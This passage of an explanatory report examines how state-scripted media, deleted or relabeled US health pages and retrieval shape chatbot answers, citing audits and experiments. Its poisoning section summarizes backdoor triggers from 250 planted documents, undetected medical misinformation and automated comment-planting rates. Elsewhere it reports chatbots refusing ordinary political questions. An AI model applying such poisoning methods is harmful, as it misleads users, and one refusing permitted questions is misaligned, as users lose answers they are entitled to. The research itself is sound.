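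If the round doesn't happen, the model can't learn the national rate, which it might otherwise have learned. It probably wouldn't have learned the group's rate anyway, but a search could have found it in one of the two papers. Without the round, neither figure would exist, so a mirror would have nothing to copy.

General knowledge of the topic would suffer much less. In Smith and colleagues' formula, halving the number of papers on a topic lowers the quality score by at most

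¼ × 0.46 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.035,

because the logistic curve's slope is never more than ¼. The formula describes differences between topics and may not predict what happens when one topic's literature shrinks. Still, it suggests that a model could go on discussing childhood vaccination in Nigeria quite competently while knowing nothing about the years without a survey.

Some American health surveys have ended without a replacement. The Federation of American Scientists' *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* lists the Drug Abuse Warning Network, which tracked drug-related visits to emergency departments. Models can still learn from the network's old figures and from papers about them. If a new synthetic opioid spreads in 2028, doctors will publish reports on individual cases, but researchers who would have used the network to estimate how many people were affected nationwide will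 have to find another source or not write their papers.

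## What happens when state-approved text fills the gap?

When documents on a subject are missing, a model learns about it from the text that remains. A government that suppresses one account of an event usually publishes another, which may make up much of that remaining text. China offers the best evidence on how this affects models, because its government does both on a huge scale and researchers can trace some of the text it scripts.

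### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings that the same algorithm produced from Chinese-language Wikipedia and from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu. Word embeddings, forerunners of today's language models, represent each word as a list of numbers. The algorithm adjusts the numbers so that words that often appear near each other end up with similar lists.

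Unlike Wikipedia, which publishes edits immediately and lets its editors stay anonymous, Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publication and requires editors to register their real names. On sensitive subjects such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. It has no page on the "June 4th Incident", the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. When researchers tried to create a page on the protest movement, the site returned an error.

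To see how each set of embeddings treated a word w such as "democracy", they compared its closeness to positive words such as "stability" and to negative ones such as "chaos". Roughly, the score is

average cos(w, positive words) − average cos(w, negative words),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two words' lists, which is higher for more similar words. They expected Baidu Baike to put democratic ideas and dissidents in a worse light than Wikipedia does, and the Communist Party in a better one. The two sources did differ significantly on democracy, freedom, collective action, and people and events in Chinese history. The difference also carried over to a practical task. Programs that learned to rate news headlines from the same examples, but started from different embeddings, gave significantly different ratings to headlines about elections or the Communist Party.

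Censorship had also slowed the growth of Chinese-language Wikipedia relative to Baidu Baike, without deleting any of its pages. China blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia in May 2015, and the site lost about 3 million page views a day. After a shorter block in 2005, even editors outside mainland China had contributed less because they had fewer readers. By 2019 Baidu Baike had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, and its size made it attractive as training data.

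### Scripted news in a training corpus

Word embeddings are far simpler than chatbots, so the result might not have carried over. *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, tested modern models in six linked studies. The studies examined state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, even if it appears in outlets that look independent.

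They had two collections of such text from China. One held 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, the team looked for this text among the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if

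(a · b) / (|a| |b|) ≥ 0.2,

where a and b list how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two documents. If each document has 500 different sequences, for example, they match when they share at least 100. That is enough overlap for human readers to suspect copying, but it doesn't require the whole page to be a copy.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was close to that average for documents about soccer or the weather, but ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% for those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. A model trained on this corpus therefore learns about China's leaders from documents that are far more likely to contain scripted text than the corpus as a whole.

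Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest came from other websites, which had presumably copied or quoted the text. A government's own pages can therefore account for a small part of its influence on a corpus. Similarly, most of what a model learns from a health survey comes from people who wrote about the survey.

The team also reports that matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's site. This comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of the scripted news on any site but leaves out copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

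Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, so the second study tested their models for memorized phrases. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state-coordinated text, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something very close to the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models trained on the phrases, but the phrases could have come from any of the sites that repeated them. A model that can complete such phrases also doesn't necessarily give slanted answers.

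### Training a model on the scripts

In the third study, the team continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese text and probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave each copy the same English-language training in answering questions.

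The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China in Chinese. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the retrained model's answer or that of a Llama 2 without the extra documents was more favorable to China. If the documents had no effect, GPT-4o should have chosen the retrained model's answer about half the time. After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, it chose that model's answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but by less.

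When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China "a democratic country". The model trained on ordinary web pages still answered yes.

The effect was strongest in Chinese. It spread most to Japanese, followed by Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. Answers in English also changed, so a developer can't assume that text in one language affects only users of that language.

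One of Nature's referees objected that a model trained almost entirely on propaganda will naturally reproduce it, while commercial models are trained on propaganda mixed with neutral and critical text. The authors replied that scripted text makes up a large share of the corpus's material on Chinese leaders, and that their models had further English training afterwards. They conceded that only a developer could run a fully realistic test. Models also tend to retain best the text they were trained on last, and the scripts came near the end of this model's training.

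The objection is a good reason not to apply the 80% figure to ChatGPT. It weakens the comparison among the three kinds of text less, because all three were added at the same stage and in the same amounts. Scripted articles shifted the model more than other state-controlled news on similar events did, so neither the Chinese language nor the choice of topics can explain the whole effect.

### The same question in two languages

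If commercial models learned from such text, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The team translated the answers so that both appeared in the same language and the assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants picked the Chinese-language answer as more favorable in 75.3% of comparisons about China and in 52.8% of those about other subjects, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

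When a model judged the answers to a larger set of questions, the share for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the higher share. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

A gap between languages could also arise simply because people who write in Chinese think better of China than people who write in English do. The sixth study therefore compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language. The team asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the local language. The lower a country's press freedom score, the more the local-language answers tended to favor its government. In the countries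 with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

Patriotism alone would not produce that pattern, unless people in countries with a controlled press also write more patriotically. The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese in place of English, so it is less likely to result from English-language news being unusually harsh about authoritarian governments. It was weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because the Claude models in particular tended to avoid judging them.

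These comparisons measured only how favorable the answers were, and a more favorable answer is not necessarily less accurate. But the pattern across countries and the training experiment together make state control of the media the most plausible explanation for much of the gap.

The researchers considered the models in the paper essentially retired by the time it appeared, so they repeated the main tests on newer ones, as they explain in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. *Model Audit*, on the project's website, gives results for nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All nine were more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the relationship with press freedom also held.

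Newer models also completed more of the memorized phrases, but the comparison is rough. *Memorization Evidence* notes that the team gave the newer models different instructions and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows a weakness of measuring bias by the gap between languages. Its Chinese answer won only 59% of the comparisons, because its English answers already favored China strongly. To get around this, *Cross-Model Audit* compares models with each other as well, using the Bradley–Terry formula

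P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ),

where sᵢ is the strength of model i's tendency to favor China in a given language. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average, so its answer would beat an average one 40 times out of 41. A model can therefore have a small language gap because it is balanced in both languages or because it is slanted in both.

### Vaccine schedules

A side study in the same project covers a subject closer to the health records that US agencies have changed. Waight and colleagues collected the official childhood vaccine schedules of 59 countries, which list 1,128 doses. They asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age in months a child should receive a given dose.

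The American schedule was the most common answer in every language. GPT-4 gave it 77.8% of the time, GPT-4o 68.8% and Claude Opus 64.8%. When the country's own schedule differed, the models still gave the American age 51 to 69% of the time.

National schedules had some influence on GPT-4o's answers. When a country's official age for a dose differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the local age an estimated 8% of the time if the country had 60% of its language's speakers, and 16.8% if it had 98%. A health ministry evidently has more influence on answers in a language that few people outside its country use.

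The questions never named a country, so a model had to infer from the language which schedule the user wanted. A parent who mentions living in Croatia might well get a better answer. The models were also old and were tested without search. Still, the study shows that public health text can affect answers much as state media does, even when nobody intends to deceive. It also shows how far one country's official advice can spread into answers for people in another country.

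### Small languages and open corpora

State media makes up a small share of the web overall but a much larger share in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched two large web corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for pages from known state media sites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. In English, state media supplied 0.2 to 0.6% of the pages in each crawl. The share was 7.8% in Belarusian, 8.3% in Turkmen and 17.8% in Uyghur, the language of a mostly Muslim people in western China.

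The Uyghur figure counts pages from any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so it is not a measure of Chinese propaganda. The dataset labels 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages as coming from outlets under editorial control, which would be about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. But that label also covers the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur and is very critical of Beijing. Norwegian Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, has a state media share of 7.7%, all from independent public broadcasters.

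In Chinese, the share was only 0.2%, against the 1.64% that matched in CulturaX. The two figures are compatible, because Li and colleagues counted pages at state media addresses, while the Nature team also found copies elsewhere. If only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, those sites supplied about

0.12 × 1.64% ≈ 0.2%

of the Chinese documents. The exact agreement is partly luck, since the corpora and lists of sites were different.

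Missing text also changed the balance of the English data. Outlets under editorial control supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump happened mostly because independent public broadcasters started blocking crawlers in 2024. Their page count fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the count for controlled outlets changed much less. These figures apply 2025 labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%, so reclassification explains only part of the increase. Training data drawn from the newest crawls would therefore contain relatively more text from controlled outlets.

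Politics enters training data through ordinary writing as well. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues had language models classify samples of mostly English documents from four open pretraining datasets. On average, 5.4% of the documents had a political leaning, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The researchers then scored the positions of the documents and of the models on eight policy issues and found a strong correlation between the two, averaging 0.88.

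That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The datasets all leaned the same way on each issue and correlated with each other at 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The researchers say they have not shown cause and effect. Their results are consistent with models absorbing the balance of opinion in their training text, but don't show what would happen if somebody changed that balance.

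### How little text is enough?

Deliberate attacks on training data, known as poisoning, can work with very few documents. In 2025, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that sets off unusual behavior. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) says this number hardly depended on the size of the model or the corpus. In 2025, Alber and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine that replacing 0.001% of a corpus's tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't have noticed the poisoning.

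These numbers don't show that rewriting 250 government pages would change what a model tells people about vaccines. A backdoor's trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so there is little other text to counteract the planted documents, whereas thousands of pages contradict a false statement about a vaccine. Attackers can also write text purely for its effect on a model and repeat one claim as often as they like, while an agency's site covers hundreds of subjects.

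A tiny percentage can also be a lot of text. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.001% of the tokens would be

0.00001 × 5.9 trillion = 59 million,

or more than 70,000 pages of 800 tokens each. In the December 2025 crawl, the CDC's entire site had fewer than about 78,000 pages. Changing one page is therefore far below the scale of Alber and colleagues' attack. An agency that rewrote much of its site around a single claim could come closer, particularly if other sites copied the new text.

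An outsider would also have to get planted text past the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment on a public web page would survive to enter a training corpus. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters, which gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which is feasible with automated commenting. Agencies and state news services can do it more easily because they control their own pages and write prose that filters tend to keep.

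The team also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text with planted comments that favored one of two rival companies, such as Pfizer and Moderna. The models came to prefer the favored company, but training them as chatbots removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. This seems to conflict with the Nature team's finding that larger commercial models had bigger language gaps. One possible reason is that developers do most of their later training in English, so a model may keep much of what it learned from Chinese text.

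The motive is usually different too. The researchers behind the Nature paper write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, though they expect attempts. China scripted its news for Chinese readers, and models learned from it because it was plentiful and free.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

Planted text is most likely to succeed on a subject that hardly anyone else covers. Researchers call a subject with little reliable text a data void, and anything published on it has unusual influence. They first used the term for search engines, but the idea applies equally to chatbots that search the web. Data voids are central to a dispute over the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

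In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. It concluded that the network was trying to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". The American Sunlight Project had given a similar warning a month earlier, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

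In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each one four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, referred to the network's sites, but only four of the 34 used the site to support a false claim.

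The main evidence for data voids is which questions produced the references. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, five closely matched obscure stories on the network's sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, and three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked. The NewsGuard questions produced 14 of the 34 references, and the obscure ones produced the other 20. The questions about debunked claims produced none, and for those the chatbots used reliable coverage.

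Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. These are serious problems, and 33% is probably far above the rate ordinary users would see. But their own study covers only 13 questions, asked in English on a single day, and a different choice of obscure stories could have changed the result considerably.

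The two explanations are also compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot cites a dubious site, and grooming is one possible reason the site exists. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Earlier research had found that hostile states may be doing this, according to *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation (Maristany de las Casas, 2025). The audit gives good reason to doubt that the network has broadly corrupted chatbots' answers, but it can't show what the network's operators intended.

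Both audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so they provide little evidence about training. NewsGuard itself, quoted in Meduza (2025), accused the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots.

Li and colleagues tested retrieval from state media more directly by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to and supplying passages from the claimants' outlets. When the passages came from only one country's outlets, the models' answers moved toward that country's claims, most strongly if the articles were in English. Combining passages from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but often further from Wikipedia's account.

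A government can create a data void by deleting its own pages. If a health agency removes the only detailed page on a rare side effect, a chatbot's next best search result could be a medical journal or a site that sells supplements.

### Adding text and deleting it

No experiment described here tested deletion directly. The Nature team added scripted articles to a model's training data, and the poisoning researchers added false text. The comparisons between languages involve missing text, because governments that control the press also censor it, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of censorship from the effect of state-scripted text.

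Publishing favorable documents and deleting critical ones can shift a corpus's balance equally. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents that praise a leader and 100 that criticize the same leader. If the government publishes another 100 favorable documents or gets 50 of the critical ones deleted, two-thirds of the corpus will be favorable. A model's general tone might change by a similar amount in both cases. But deletion also removes any fact that appeared only in those 50 documents, which a model could still learn if the government had only added text.

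In the experiments that filtered out a whole subject, researchers removed text but did not replace it with a one-sided account. To separate the effects of removal and replacement, someone would have to train several models from scratch: one on the full corpus, one with the scripted documents removed, and one with the same number of critical documents removed. This would be expensive even for small models, and it could still miss critical documents that people never wrote because they feared punishment.

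### Refusals

Some political behavior in models comes from what developers do after pretraining, rather than from text added to or missing from the pretraining data. Developers teach a model to refuse certain requests, and they may also add filters around it. Chinese rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A model that won't discuss the 1989 protests may still have been trained on a great deal of text about them.

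Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied such refusals in ten models from China, the United States and the open-weight community. They changed only the place that a political request concerned. The Chinese models refused much more often when the place was China than when it was a foreign or fictional country. These models also refused help with organizing people more often than they refused to express political opinions, even when the organizing was peaceful and supported the government. Scholars have found a similar priority in China's censorship of social media, which tolerates a fair amount of criticism but suppresses posts that could bring crowds together.

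A lack of text about Chinese politics is probably not the only cause of the refusals. It would more likely make a model answer poorly than refuse, and it would be unlikely to make the model treat organizing differently from complaining. However, the researchers can't tell which stage of development produced the refusals, and training data may contribute.

Refusals also complicate the tests of favorability. In the newer tests on the project's website, the Nature team left out every question that a model refused in either language. *Model Audit* reports that this removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results for those two models cover only the questions they answered in both languages, which may well be the less sensitive ones.

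## How could the US changes affect answers on vaccines, gender and health disparities?

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the US changes on a trained model. That would require training two models on corpora that differ only in the federal pages, one with the 2024 versions and the other with the 2025 versions. For now, any prediction about models' answers is an inference from audits of commercial chatbots, experiments on other kinds of text, and the amount of independent material on each subject.

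The amount of other material available on each topic varies greatly. Thousands of pages contradict the CDC's new text on vaccines and autism. Medical bodies disagree about how to treat minors with gender dysphoria, so adding or removing documents can change an AI model's answer. When a federal survey drops a question, there may be no other source for the data it collected.

### Vaccines and autism

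Most text on vaccines and autism still supports the CDC's old statement that studies have found no link, rather than its November 2025 rewrite, which says the studies haven't ruled one out. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, counted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries. Health officials in Illinois, New York and Hawaii also rejected the CDC's new claim within days, according to Black Enterprise's *Health Leaders Criticize CDC Website Change* (2025).

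The rewrite also prompted more published criticism of it. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* reprinted the old wording and called it accurate. KFF Health News quoted an autistic people's advocacy group that called the new claims "lies". A crawler will collect these articles along with the new page, though the articles have to repeat the CDC's claim to reject it.

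The administration also keeps adding text critical of vaccines. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported in August that Trump had issued an order on childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. Kennedy's own research had not yet produced evidence of a link.

Models may also give a government page more weight than other pages. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this on 13 open models with invented facts. Each model read two tables that disagreed about, say, a fictional person's date of birth, and had to pick one. The researchers then named a source for each table, such as a civil registry or a social media user, and measured the change:

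source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to table A's answer. If naming a registry as table A's source raises that probability from 50% to 65%, the preference is 0.15.

Overall, the models favored information from government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers repeated the claim from a less credible source, the models could favor that claim instead. By that logic, a model would favor a single CDC page over a single blog, but could favor a dozen hospital websites over the CDC. The new CDC text could gain influence in the same way if enough anti-vaccine sites quoted it.

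The models in this experiment had no prior knowledge of the invented people, but chatbots have already been trained on a great deal of text about vaccines. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favored passages that agreed with their training data. A chatbot that finds the new CDC page will therefore probably still say, accurately, that vaccines don't cause autism, and perhaps that the CDC now disputes this.

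A vaguer answer seems a more realistic danger than a false one. A chatbot could repeat the CDC's new wording to a parent without adding anything. According to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025), 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but most people were unsure rather than convinced. A vague answer would presumably affect unsure people most.

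### Vaccine audits before and after the rewrite

Siebielec and Raciborski (2026), in *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, tested four free chatbots between March 24 and 27, 2026, four months after the rewrite. They asked each 90 multiple-choice questions from a vaccine website run by Poland's National Institute of Public Health. Gemini got 88 right (98%), DeepSeek 87 (97%), Copilot 83 (92%) and ChatGPT 77 (86%).

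These scores are good, but they are weak evidence about how the CDC's page affects chatbot answers. The researchers asked their questions in Polish, several questions concerned Poland's own vaccination rules, and none of the nine topics was autism. The chatbots may also not have been trained on the new page. Although JoyAI-LLM Flash came out a month after the audit, its web data ended before the rewrite. If the commercial models' training data ended similarly early, the new text could have reached them only through search.

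One group of errors does concern a subject on which US advice had changed, COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2025 Kennedy announced that the CDC would no longer recommend them for healthy children. ChatGPT and Copilot both chose the wrong reason for vaccinating children against COVID-19, and both missed a question on whether the mRNA in the vaccines has long-term side effects. But both chatbots used versions of the same OpenAI model, and nobody had asked them these questions before the policy changed, so the errors could easily be unrelated to the change.

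*Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (Reis, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) reported an even better result, but from tests done before the rewrite. The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven myths from a list by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. One prompt asked whether the myth was true, and the other asserted that experts agreed with it and asked for supporting evidence. Two medical experts, who didn't know which model had written which answer, judged that all 66 answers refuted the myth.

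If the 66 answers were independent, a result of no failures would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about

3/66 ≈ 4.5%.

The test covered only eleven myths, so the real uncertainty is larger. The researchers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines, though the blind rating limits how much that could have affected the scores. They date the test to July 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August, so that date can't be right for all the answers. The test very probably still took place before November.

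An earlier audit had a much less favorable result. In February 2025, researchers led from the University of California, Los Angeles, asked five chatbots ten questions in each of five subjects, including vaccines. About half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP News' *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines, but the researchers rated 22% of those answers as problematic, the medical reference service epocrates reports. Because these errors came before the CDC's rewrite, a bad answer about vaccines today doesn't prove that the rewrite caused it.

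The three audits used different questions, models and scoring, so comparing their percentages can't reveal a trend. Researchers could easily repeat Reis and colleagues' 22 prompts on the same models, if they are still available, once with the old CDC page supplied and once with the new one. This would measure how the change to the page affects answers when a model is given the page, but not how it affects answers through training.

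### Treatment of minors with gender dysphoria

Gender dysphoria is distress that people feel because their gender identity doesn't match their sex. Some adolescents with this diagnosis take puberty blockers, which pause puberty, and later testosterone or estrogen. Medical organizations disagree about whether adolescents should take these treatments.

The Cass Review, which England's National Health Service commissioned, reported in April 2024. For the review, researchers at the University of York assessed 103 studies of puberty blockers and hormones, and rated two as high quality, 58 as moderate and 43 as low. They found too little evidence to tell whether blockers improve mental health, and some suggestive evidence that hormones do so in the short term. The review advised extreme caution about giving hormones before the age of 18. Britain has since barred new prescriptions of blockers for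 this purpose to under-18s outside research. Finland had already adopted a more cautious policy in 2020, and Sweden in 2022.

Other European bodies read similar evidence differently. In a 2025 guideline, medical societies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland acknowledge that the evidence is limited but allow both treatments after a careful assessment of each patient.

In the United States, the Endocrine Society and the American Academy of Pediatrics support access to puberty blockers and hormones. In 2023 the academy reaffirmed its policy and commissioned a systematic review. American associations are more divided on surgery. In February 2026 the American Society of Plastic Surgeons advised delaying it until patients are at least 19.

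The two sides disagree more about what to do when the studies are weak than about how good the studies are. In its 2017 guideline, the Endocrine Society suggested suppressing puberty but rated the evidence for it as low quality. Supporters argue that waiting also does harm, because puberty causes permanent changes, and that doctors use many treatments for children on similar evidence. Critics reply that hormones have lasting effects, including on fertility, and that most of the studies had no comparison group, so they can't show whether patients improved because of the drugs, therapy or the passage of time.

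The US government has reversed its position in this dispute. An executive order of January 28, 2025, required HHS to withdraw 2022 guidance that supported gender-affirming care and to publish its own review of the evidence. The review, published that May, found very low certainty that the treatments help and put more emphasis on psychotherapy. The American Academy of Pediatrics said the review misrepresented the medical consensus.

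Suppose a chatbot searches for medical opinion on puberty blockers and finds five documents: statements from two American associations, the 2022 HHS guidance, the Cass Review and Sweden's policy. It might report that most sources support the treatment. If HHS's 2025 review replaces the 2022 guidance, three of the five documents urge caution, and the chatbot might report that most sources do. Its answer could change this way even if every document accurately states its organization's position.

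Both summaries would be flawed, because counting organizations is a poor way to measure evidence. A better answer would explain that the studies are mostly weak and that medical bodies disagree about how to act on them. A model could learn to give that answer only if its training data contained documents from both sides.

Removing one side's text doesn't always make a model less accurate. Before 2025, federal pages generally presented the treatment as better established than the York researchers found, so a model that relied on them may have overstated the agreement among experts. Removing those pages could correct that error at first and then cause the opposite one. The same would apply if a later administration deleted the 2025 review.

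The effect is probably modest for models that answer from their training data, because the associations' statements are on their own websites, the studies are in journals, and the press has covered the Cass Review heavily. Answers to the narrower question of what the US government recommends are the most likely to change. A model trained before 2025 and a chatbot that searches today could well give opposite answers to that question, each correct for its date.

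Any wider effect on how models write about transgender people will be hard to detect. *Revealed*, an investigation for the news site QueerAF (Parsons, 2026), reported that AI models framed trans people as medical or legal issues in 94% of responses. Federal deletions could have contributed by removing ordinary health information for trans people. But models might have written this way anyway, because so much news coverage of trans people concerns lawsuits and medical treatment.

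### Figures that go stale or change meaning

If a survey drops its question about gender identity, a model can only repeat the last available estimate. In August 2025 the Williams Institute used CDC surveys from 2021 to 2023 to estimate that 2.8 million Americans aged 13 and over were transgender, about 1% of that age group. If federal surveys no longer include the question, nobody can update that estimate by the same method. Private polls could partly replace the federal surveys, but few have enough respondents to produce estimates for every state.

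Maternal deaths show how much a few years can matter. According to the CDC's figures, 69.9 Black women and 26.6 white women died for every 100,000 live births in 2021, during the pandemic. In 2023 the rates were 50.3 and 14.5. The ratio between them went from

69.9/26.6 ≈ 2.6 to 50.3/14.5 ≈ 3.5.

A model that gave the 2021 figures as current in 2023 would have overstated Black women's death rate by 39% and understated the gap between Black and white women.

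These rates come from death certificates, which states still collect. The information that could help explain the gap is at greater risk. PRAMS, the survey whose national results the CDC no longer publishes, asks new mothers about prenatal care, smoking, depression and other conditions around pregnancy. In a few years a model may be able to give a current death rate but only old national figures on the care women received. It could combine the two in one answer, and the reader would have no reason to suspect they come from different years.

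Relabeled data can cause a different kind of mistake. Suppose a survey asked 10,000 people for their gender, and 100 of them would have answered differently if asked for their sex at birth. If an agency then renames the column "Sex", at most 1% of the answers are mislabeled, so a model that uses the table to estimate how many women smoke will be nearly right.

The new label does much more damage to answers about those 100 people. They can no longer be identified as a group. If the table contains a case of prostate cancer under "Female", a model or a data-cleaning program may treat it as a typing error. A model could also describe the survey question to a researcher as being about sex, when it was about gender.

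Crawlers collect few bare tables, so models are more likely to pick up this mistake from a dataset's documentation or from a file that a user uploads. The risk from documentation depends on whether agencies changed it along with the column names. Most of the relabeled datasets that Freilich and Kesselheim found had no note about the change, so a model usually has no indication that the labels are different.

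### The government's own chatbot

An agency's edit to a web page can reach users the same day through chatbots that retrieve pages to answer questions. The most direct example is America.gov, a chatbot the White House launched on September 29, 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

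According to the site, its answers come "only from official government sources". This restriction is a reasonable way to keep out bad information on most subjects, but it also excludes most of the hospitals, medical associations and news outlets that contradict the CDC on autism. A chatbot with this restriction would retrieve the CDC's page, whose heading and text contradict each other. It could quote either one and correctly cite the CDC.

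Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist, asked the government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects for *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (CBS News). She reported that some answers were right and others wrong, and that its health answers cite agencies Kennedy runs, including the CDC. Kennedy had said on launch day that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A second opinion from AI isn't independent if the officials who promote it also control the pages it draws on.

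Official sources can also contradict officials. In August, Trump said that the United States was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. Legum (2026) checked this claim with the America.gov chatbot in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. The chatbot answered that the country does not require 72 shots and that the CDC only gives guidance to clinicians. It added that CDC materials describe protecting children from 14 diseases before age 2, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The CDC's existing text was enough to correct the president, but the chatbot would probably answer differently if the agency rewrote that text.

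### Were the sources or the instructions responsible?

America.gov's answers on other subjects changed within hours of the launch. On Tuesday morning it told Legum that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That afternoon it refused to answer the same question, and by the evening it was answering questions of this kind again. The bureau's price data almost certainly didn't change in that time, so the chatbot's design or operation must have caused the changes.

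Reporters found the same pattern on Wednesday. Around 9:15 a.m., America.gov refused to tell Avery Lotz of Axios who had won the 2020 election, saying it does not provide "political commentary". *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an editor in New Jersey also got refusals, while a colleague in Arkansas got the answer that Joe Biden had won. By the time the article appeared, Lotz was getting answers again.

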